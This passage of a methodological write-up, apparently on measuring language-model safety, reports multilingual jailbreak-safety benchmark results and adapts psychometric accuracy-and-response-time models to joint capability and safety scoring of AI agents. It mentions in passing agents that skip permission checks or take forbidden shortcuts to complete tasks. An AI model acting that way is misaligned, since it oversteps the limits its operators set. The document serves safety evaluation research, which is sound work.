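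English had the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations, reversing the expected drop in safety outside English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with the highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. The 61 configurations come from only 16 language models, so the 22 reversals are much weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be. Still, 22 of 53 configurations also showed a reversal on a second dataset, XSafety, including eight from GPT.

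Particular gaps were most common in the languages with the least training text. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder than their English difficulty and the general effect of the language would predict. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more common for physical crimes, such as theft, than for abstract harms, such as discrimination.

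Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it accounted for some extreme cases. One translator turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with large gaps and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution. Zhang and colleagues treat these mismatches as only a possible cause of the gaps because the sample was small.

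They also conclude that safety is mainly a single trait. The first factor was about seven times as large as the second in the MultiJail responses and 3.3 times as large in XSafety, barely above their threshold of 3. However, refusal is always the better-scored response in MultiJail, so a single trait there means that language models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others. This is consistent with the separate traits that appear when benchmarks also include harmless requests, copyright or factual questions.

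The division predicted hidden responses well. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response receives a higher predicted probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The AUC was 0.94 for randomly hidden responses, compared with 0.89 for the best simpler rule, and 0.88 for a language missing from the fitting data. For a missing family of language models, the average for each prompt in each language had a higher AUC (0.86) than the statistical model (0.83), because the statistical model had no responses from which to estimate that family's safety.

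With only one trait, the equation cannot distinguish a refusal from a failure to understand the request. A language model that reads Javanese badly could seem safe in that language because it does not understand what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues checked the Grok responses and found misunderstanding in only 2.2% of them. After they corrected for it, Grok's unsafe rate in English was still six to nine percentage points higher than in the languages with the least training text.

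## Two latent traits for two outcomes of the same item

BenchMIRT infers two traits from a single pass-or-fail result on each item. When every run has separate capability and safety scores, the analyst can tie each trait to its own outcome, which also fixes the rotation of the axes. Psychologists have long had data with two outcomes per item, because computerised tests record both whether an answer is correct and how long it took. The closest precedent is the hierarchical model of accuracy and response time in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (van der Linden, 2007).

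### Accuracy and response time

The lower level has one equation for each outcome. In the version that van der Linden (2005) set out in a research report of the same title, the chance of a correct answer follows an ordinary IRT curve, with an ability trait for the person and a discrimination, difficulty and guessing floor for the item. The time T that person j spends on item i follows

ln T(i, j) = β(i) − τ(j) + noise

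where β(i) is the item's time intensity and τ(j) is the person's speed. The logarithm makes the skewed distribution of times roughly normal. If an item typically takes 60 seconds at speed 0, it typically takes someone with a speed of 0.2 about 60 × exp(−0.2) = 49 seconds.

An item's time intensity is different from its difficulty. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) compares the sum of two three-digit numbers with a longer sum that also includes two two-digit numbers. The longer sum takes more time, but anyone who can do the shorter one will seldom get the longer one wrong. Similarly, deleting a folder is easy for an agent but can be very risky.

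The upper level describes how these quantities vary together. Each person's ability and speed come from a bivariate normal distribution, whose correlation shows whether more able people work faster. Each item's parameters come from another multivariate normal distribution, which includes a correlation between difficulty and time intensity. The model makes the strong assumption that, given the traits and item parameters, whether an answer is correct is independent of how long it took.

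Van der Linden calls the framework "plug-and-play" because an analyst can replace the equation for either outcome and keep the rest. To model capability and safety, an analyst can therefore replace the equation for time with one for safe or unsafe behaviour.

### What the correlations looked like in real tests

Van der Linden reports both correlations for four tests. A positive value in the middle column means that more able people worked faster, and a positive value in the last column means that harder items took longer.

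| Test | Ability and speed | Difficulty and time intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, US armed forces | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Accountancy licence | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Business school admission, quantitative | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The arithmetic test shows why the two levels need separate correlations. Ability and speed were almost unrelated, yet more able people spent substantially more time on the test. The test was adaptive, so it gave more able people harder items, which took longer.

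The same thing could happen with safety. Suppose capability and safety are uncorrelated across language models, the two difficulties have a correlation of 0.65 across items, all traits and difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, and every discrimination is 1. Two language models have average safety, but one is a standard deviation above average in capability and the other a standard deviation below. If an evaluator gives each model items that match its capability, the more capable model behaves safely in about 30% of runs and the less capable one in about 70%. A company that gives its hardest work to its most capable agent would see a similar gap in its incident reports.

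The correlation between ability and speed also depends on the testing conditions. Van der Linden suggests that more able people manage their time better, so they speed up when the time limit is tight and slow down when they have plenty of time. This would explain why the correlation changes sign between tests, although the four tests differ in many other ways.

He also separates the correlation across people from the trade-off within one person. Anyone who hurries makes more mistakes, but the people who work fastest may still be the most accurate. Plaut's ToolEmu results show the same pattern. Helpfulness and safety were positively correlated across off-the-shelf language models, but retraining a model mostly raised one while lowering the other. *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests* calls such traits "effective" because they describe performance at whatever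 trade-off the person chose. A new system prompt can change a language model's trade-off, so an analyst should keep the prompt constant or estimate separate traits for each prompt.

### An application to language models

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the hierarchical model to the accuracy of language models and the length of their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The data covered four mathematics benchmarks and 138 entries from just over 80 open-source language models, tested under two kinds of prompt. Ability and speed had a strong negative correlation on every benchmark, so more capable models tended to write longer chains of thought. The correlation was stronger on harder benchmarks.

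Their formula also shows how much a second outcome can improve the estimate of the first trait. The second outcome adds at most 1/(1 − ρ²) − 1 to the precision, where ρ is the correlation between the traits and precision is 1 divided by the squared standard error. At a correlation of −0.8, this is 1.8, about as much as three more well-matched items with a discrimination of 1 would add. At 0.3 it is only 0.1. The addition does not grow with the length of the test, so it can help on a competition paper with 30 questions but hardly matters on a benchmark with 500. Unless capability and safety are very closely related, the main reason to model them together is to learn how they are related, not to rank language models more precisely.

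Xu and colleagues estimated a difficulty and a typical reasoning length for every question. They interpreted the stronger correlation between the two on harder benchmarks as a sign that harder questions require more computation. But they treated the item parameters as fixed unknowns, without a joint distribution, so their statistical model has no parameter for this correlation. They also kept the assumption that accuracy and length are independent given the traits. Their limit of 10,240 tokens (pieces of words) may violate this assumption, because a run that reaches the limit is long and probably also wrong.

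### The adaptation to capability and safety

No published evaluation appears to have fitted this hierarchical model to capability and safety, so what follows is an adaptation. Each language model m has a capability trait θ(C, m) and a safety trait θ(S, m). Each item i has a difficulty d and a discrimination α for each outcome. A run passes on outcome k, which is C or S, if

α(k, i) × [θ(k, m) − d(k, i)] + ε(k, m, i, r) > 0

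The two errors of a run are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ(ε), as in the bivariate probit. The model is the two-parameter model with a normal curve instead of a logistic one, because a normal curve makes the two outcomes easy to correlate.

The two traits of a language model come from a bivariate normal distribution with means 0, variances 1 and correlation ρ(θ). The analyst has to fix both variances because a pass or fail has no unit of measurement, whereas van der Linden could estimate the variance of speed because response times are measured in seconds. The item parameters ln α(C, i), d(C, i), ln α(S, i) and d(S, i) come from a four-dimensional normal distribution, in which ρ(d) is the correlation between the two difficulties. Modelling the discriminations on the log scale keeps them positive.

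| Question | Parameter | Meaning of a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Are abler language models safer? | ρ(θ) | Language models with more capability also have more safety |
| Are harder items riskier? | ρ(d) | Items that are hard to solve are also hard to handle safely |
| Do success and safety go together within a run? | ρ(ε) | A run that goes unexpectedly well on one outcome tends to do so on the other |

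To write the likelihood, let η(k, m, i) = α(k, i) × [θ(k, m) − d(k, i)], and let s(k) be +1 if the run passed on outcome k and −1 if it failed. A single expression then gives the probability of whichever of the four cells the run fell into:

P(run) = Φ₂(s(C) × η(C, m, i), s(S) × η(S, m, i); s(C) × s(S) × ρ(ε))

For an unsafe success, for example, s(C) is +1 and s(S) is −1, so the sign of the correlation reverses. The full likelihood is

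L = ∫ [ ∏ₘ ∏ᵢ ∏ᵣ P(run) ] × [ ∏ₘ φ₂(θ(m); ρ(θ)) ] × [ ∏ᵢ f(ψ(i)) ] dθ dψ

Here θ(m) contains the two traits of language model m, and φ₂ is their joint density. ψ(i) contains the four parameters of item i, and f is their joint density. The integral is over all possible values of the traits and item parameters.

The likelihood has 16 unknowns regardless of the number of items: four means and ten variances and covariances for the item parameters, plus ρ(θ) and ρ(ε). Treating each item's four parameters as separate unknowns would require 600 for 150 items. The joint distribution also pulls the parameter estimates for poorly measured items towards the average, which helps when few language models have attempted each item.

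Analysts usually estimate such models by Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given the others. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* (Fox, Klotzke and Simsek, 2023) presents free software that does this for accuracy and response time. An analyst with two yes-or-no outcomes would have to replace the software's response-time model with one for the second outcome, or write the equations above in a general-purpose Bayesian program.

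### What the residual correlation changes

Van der Linden's framework assumes three kinds of local independence. Given the traits and item parameters, the answers to different items are independent, the response times on different items are independent, and the answer and response time on the same item are independent. In the adaptation, ρ(ε) relaxes only the third assumption, so different items are still linked only through the traits.

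If a language model's two traits are each 0.31 above the item's corresponding difficulty, and both discriminations are 1, its chance of passing is 0.622 for each outcome. The two columns give the four pass/fail combinations without and with a residual correlation between the outcomes.

| Result of a run | ρ(ε) = 0 | ρ(ε) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Unsafe success | 23.5% | 17.5% |
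| Safe failure | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Unsafe failure | 14.3% | 20.3% |

The separate pass rates are 62.2% in both columns, but unsafe failures are 42% more common in the right-hand column. Someone who needed an agent that rarely fails both ways at once would underestimate the risk by assuming independence.

In the same example, an IRT model for C alone and another for S alone would fit both columns equally well, so good separate fits cannot show that the outcomes are independent within a run. This leaves a gap in Van der Linden's argument for conditional independence. Van der Linden reasons that if one IRT model fits the answers and another model fits the times, the traits have captured everything about the person, so nothing remains that could link the two outcomes. The analyst therefore has to test independence on the pairs of scores.

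### Tests of the assumption in psychology

Van der Linden and Cees Glas developed such a test, and in 2010 they reported violations in 56 of 96 items. But with many test-takers, even a tiny dependence is statistically significant. On the accountancy exam, van der Linden found that the average violation shifted response times by 0.47 seconds, on items that took about a minute on average. He concluded that the violations were negligible and had no systematic pattern.

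The model may fit real data poorly and be too restrictive, according to *What Can We Learn from a Semiparametric Factor Analysis of Item Responses* (2023). *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time* reports that analysts commonly find dependence between the two sets of residuals.

The dependence between capability and safety is likely to be stronger, because one action can determine both. Asking the user first can help with both, as on the Wajo trap tasks, while an agent that skips a permission check may finish a task because it broke the rule. I would therefore estimate ρ(ε) from the start instead of assuming it is zero and looking for violations later.

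These two examples also suggest that the residual correlation differs between items. If it is +0.4 on half of them and −0.4 on the other half, a single ρ(ε) estimated across all items will be close to zero and appear to support independence. The analyst can let ρ(ε) depend on the type of task, or compare the number of safe successes on each item with the numbers in datasets simulated under independence.

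Psychologists have also tried to explain dependence without a correlation. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* assumes that a person answers each item in one of two states, one of which tends to produce faster responses. For agents, the two states might be starting a run by checking for permission and starting it by acting. Such states could make the dependence much stronger in some cells of the four-cell table than a normal distribution allows.

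*Distinguishing Fast and Slow Processes in Accuracy* (Coomans, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) reduced response time to fast or slow, so its data have the same form as C and S. It compared statistical models with and without conditional independence, along with a two-process model. For agents, the capability equation could similarly have different parameters for safe and unsafe runs, which would allow for differences that a single residual correlation cannot describe. For example, an item might discriminate well between strong and weak language models when they obey the rules, but poorly when a forbidden shortcut makes the task easy for all of them.

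### Testlet and bifactor models

A testlet is a group of items that share something, such as a reading passage. Testlet models give each person an extra effect for each group, which can account for someone doing badly on all of a passage's questions because they misunderstood it. An analyst can treat the capability and safety scores of one item as a testlet with two members by adding the same random effect g(m, i), with mean 0 and variance v, to both η(C, m, i) and η(S, m, i).

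With one run per item, this effect gives the two outcomes a residual correlation of v/(1 + v), so a variance of 0.67 produces the correlation of 0.4 in the example. The discriminations must be 29% larger to give the same pass rates, because the added effect increases the unexplained variation. Apart from this change of scale, the testlet model and the model with a residual correlation make identical predictions for single runs.

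In the testlet form, the shared effect g can only make the outcomes agree more, because its variance cannot be negative. To represent a trade-off, the analyst has to add g to one outcome and subtract it from the other. Estimating ρ(ε) directly is simpler because ρ(ε) can be positive or negative.

With repeated runs, pairing C from one run with S from another distinguishes the two forms. An effect g(m, i) stays the same whenever the language model attempts the item, while ρ(ε) applies only to the two scores of one run. In the example, both scores are passes in 44.7% of these cross-run pairs if the whole association comes from g(m, i), and in 38.7% if it comes from ρ(ε).

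A bifactor model, which Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford introduced in 1937, has a general trait that affects every response and further traits that each affect one group of responses. An analyst could use one general trait, one trait for all capability scores and one for all safety scores. This model can be equivalent to the hierarchical model, so its general trait does not necessarily represent a quality that the hierarchical model leaves out. For example, if the general trait accounts for half the variance of each outcome's overall trait, the predictions are the same as those of two traits with a correlation of 0.5.

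Another bifactor design gives each item or family of items its own trait. Two scores per item are too few to estimate how strongly each score depends on the item's trait, because the data determine only the product of the two weights. Larger families solve this problem. In AgentBoundary, for example, each family has eight scores, from four related tasks with two grades each. *Joint Testlet Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Paired Local Item Dependence* models a similar structure in accuracy and response time, where items that belong together can be linked on both outcomes.

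### The data it needs

People remember questions they have already answered, so psychologists can seldom repeat an item. Van der Linden notes that one answer and one response time per person and item cannot show how the two are correlated for that person on that item. An analyst can estimate an average residual correlation by assuming it is the same throughout the data. Language models can attempt an item many times without memory of earlier attempts, so the analyst can check which individual correlations make up this average.

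With one run per item, ρ(ε) combines a language model's persistent weak spots with run noise. Suppose the persistent effects have a variance of 0.5 and a correlation of +0.6 between outcomes, while the run noise has a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.4. An analyst with single runs would find a residual correlation of (0.3 − 0.4)/1.5 = −0.07 and might conclude that no link exists. With repeated runs, the analyst can add the pair c(C, m, i) and c(S, m, i) from the four-part equation and estimate both correlations. Without this pair, the analysis would also count five runs with the same weak spot as five independent pieces of evidence.

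As in the ToolEmu mixed model, the number of language models limits the precision of ρ(θ), and the number of items limits that of ρ(d). Even with perfectly measured traits, a ρ(θ) of 0.3 across 30 independent language models would have a standard error of about 0.17, and a ρ(d) of 0.5 across 150 items would have one of at least 0.06. Xu and colleagues prove that their version is identifiable if at least three items discriminate on each trait, but identifiability only means that unlimited data would determine the parameters, so estimates from a small panel of language models may still be too imprecise to be informative.

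Items must also vary on both outcomes. If every language model passes an item on safety, the data cannot show how low its safety difficulty is, and if all items are equally risky, ρ(d) has no meaning. High pass rates also weaken the evidence about ρ(ε). Suppose 30 language models each attempt 150 items once, for a total of 4,500 runs. If the true residual correlation is zero and the traits and difficulties are known, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.02 when both pass rates are 50%, 0.07 when they are 95% and 0.21 when they are 99%. At 99%, the analyst would expect fewer than one of the 4,500 runs to fail on both outcomes.

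### A simulation to check the estimates

Before fitting the hierarchical model to real scores, an analyst should check whether it can recover known correlations from a simulated dataset of the planned size. A reasonable test sets ρ(θ) to +0.3, ρ(d) to +0.5 and ρ(ε) to −0.4. If all three had the same sign, the analyst might not notice if the estimates mixed them up.

For each simulated dataset, a program draws 30 pairs of traits and 150 sets of item parameters from their distributions. It draws persistent effects for each language model on each item, generates three runs with correlated errors, and converts the results to passes and fails. The analyst then fits the hierarchical model without using the true values and records an estimate and a 95% interval for each correlation. Xu and colleagues repeated each of their simulations 200 times, and the same number would suit this one. Comparing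 the average estimate of each correlation with its true value shows whether there is bias. About 190 of the 200 intervals should contain the true value, and fewer than about 184 would suggest that the intervals are too narrow.

The exercise is worth repeating with 10 and 100 language models, with one run instead of three, and with safety pass rates of 95%. Xu and colleagues tried 100, 200 and 500 language models and found that errors fell as the number rose, but even 100 is more than most safety studies have. They also generated their data under conditional independence, so they did not test what happens when it fails.

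To see how much assuming independence matters, the analyst can fit a version with ρ(ε) fixed at zero to data in which it is −0.4. With one run per item and no persistent effects, an approximate calculation suggests that the estimate of ρ(d) would fall from 0.50 to about 0.48 with 30 language models and to about 0.45 with ten. It would fall because the errors in an item's two estimated difficulties come from the same runs and are therefore correlated. These errors are smaller with more language models. The estimate of ρ(θ) would hardly change, because each trait estimate averages over 150 items. Assuming independence would therefore have little effect on the estimated correlations across language models and across items, but the analyst would not learn how the two outcomes are related within a single run.

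The simulation should also give language models from the same developer similar traits, to show how much too narrow the intervals for ρ(θ) are when the fit treats these language models as independent.
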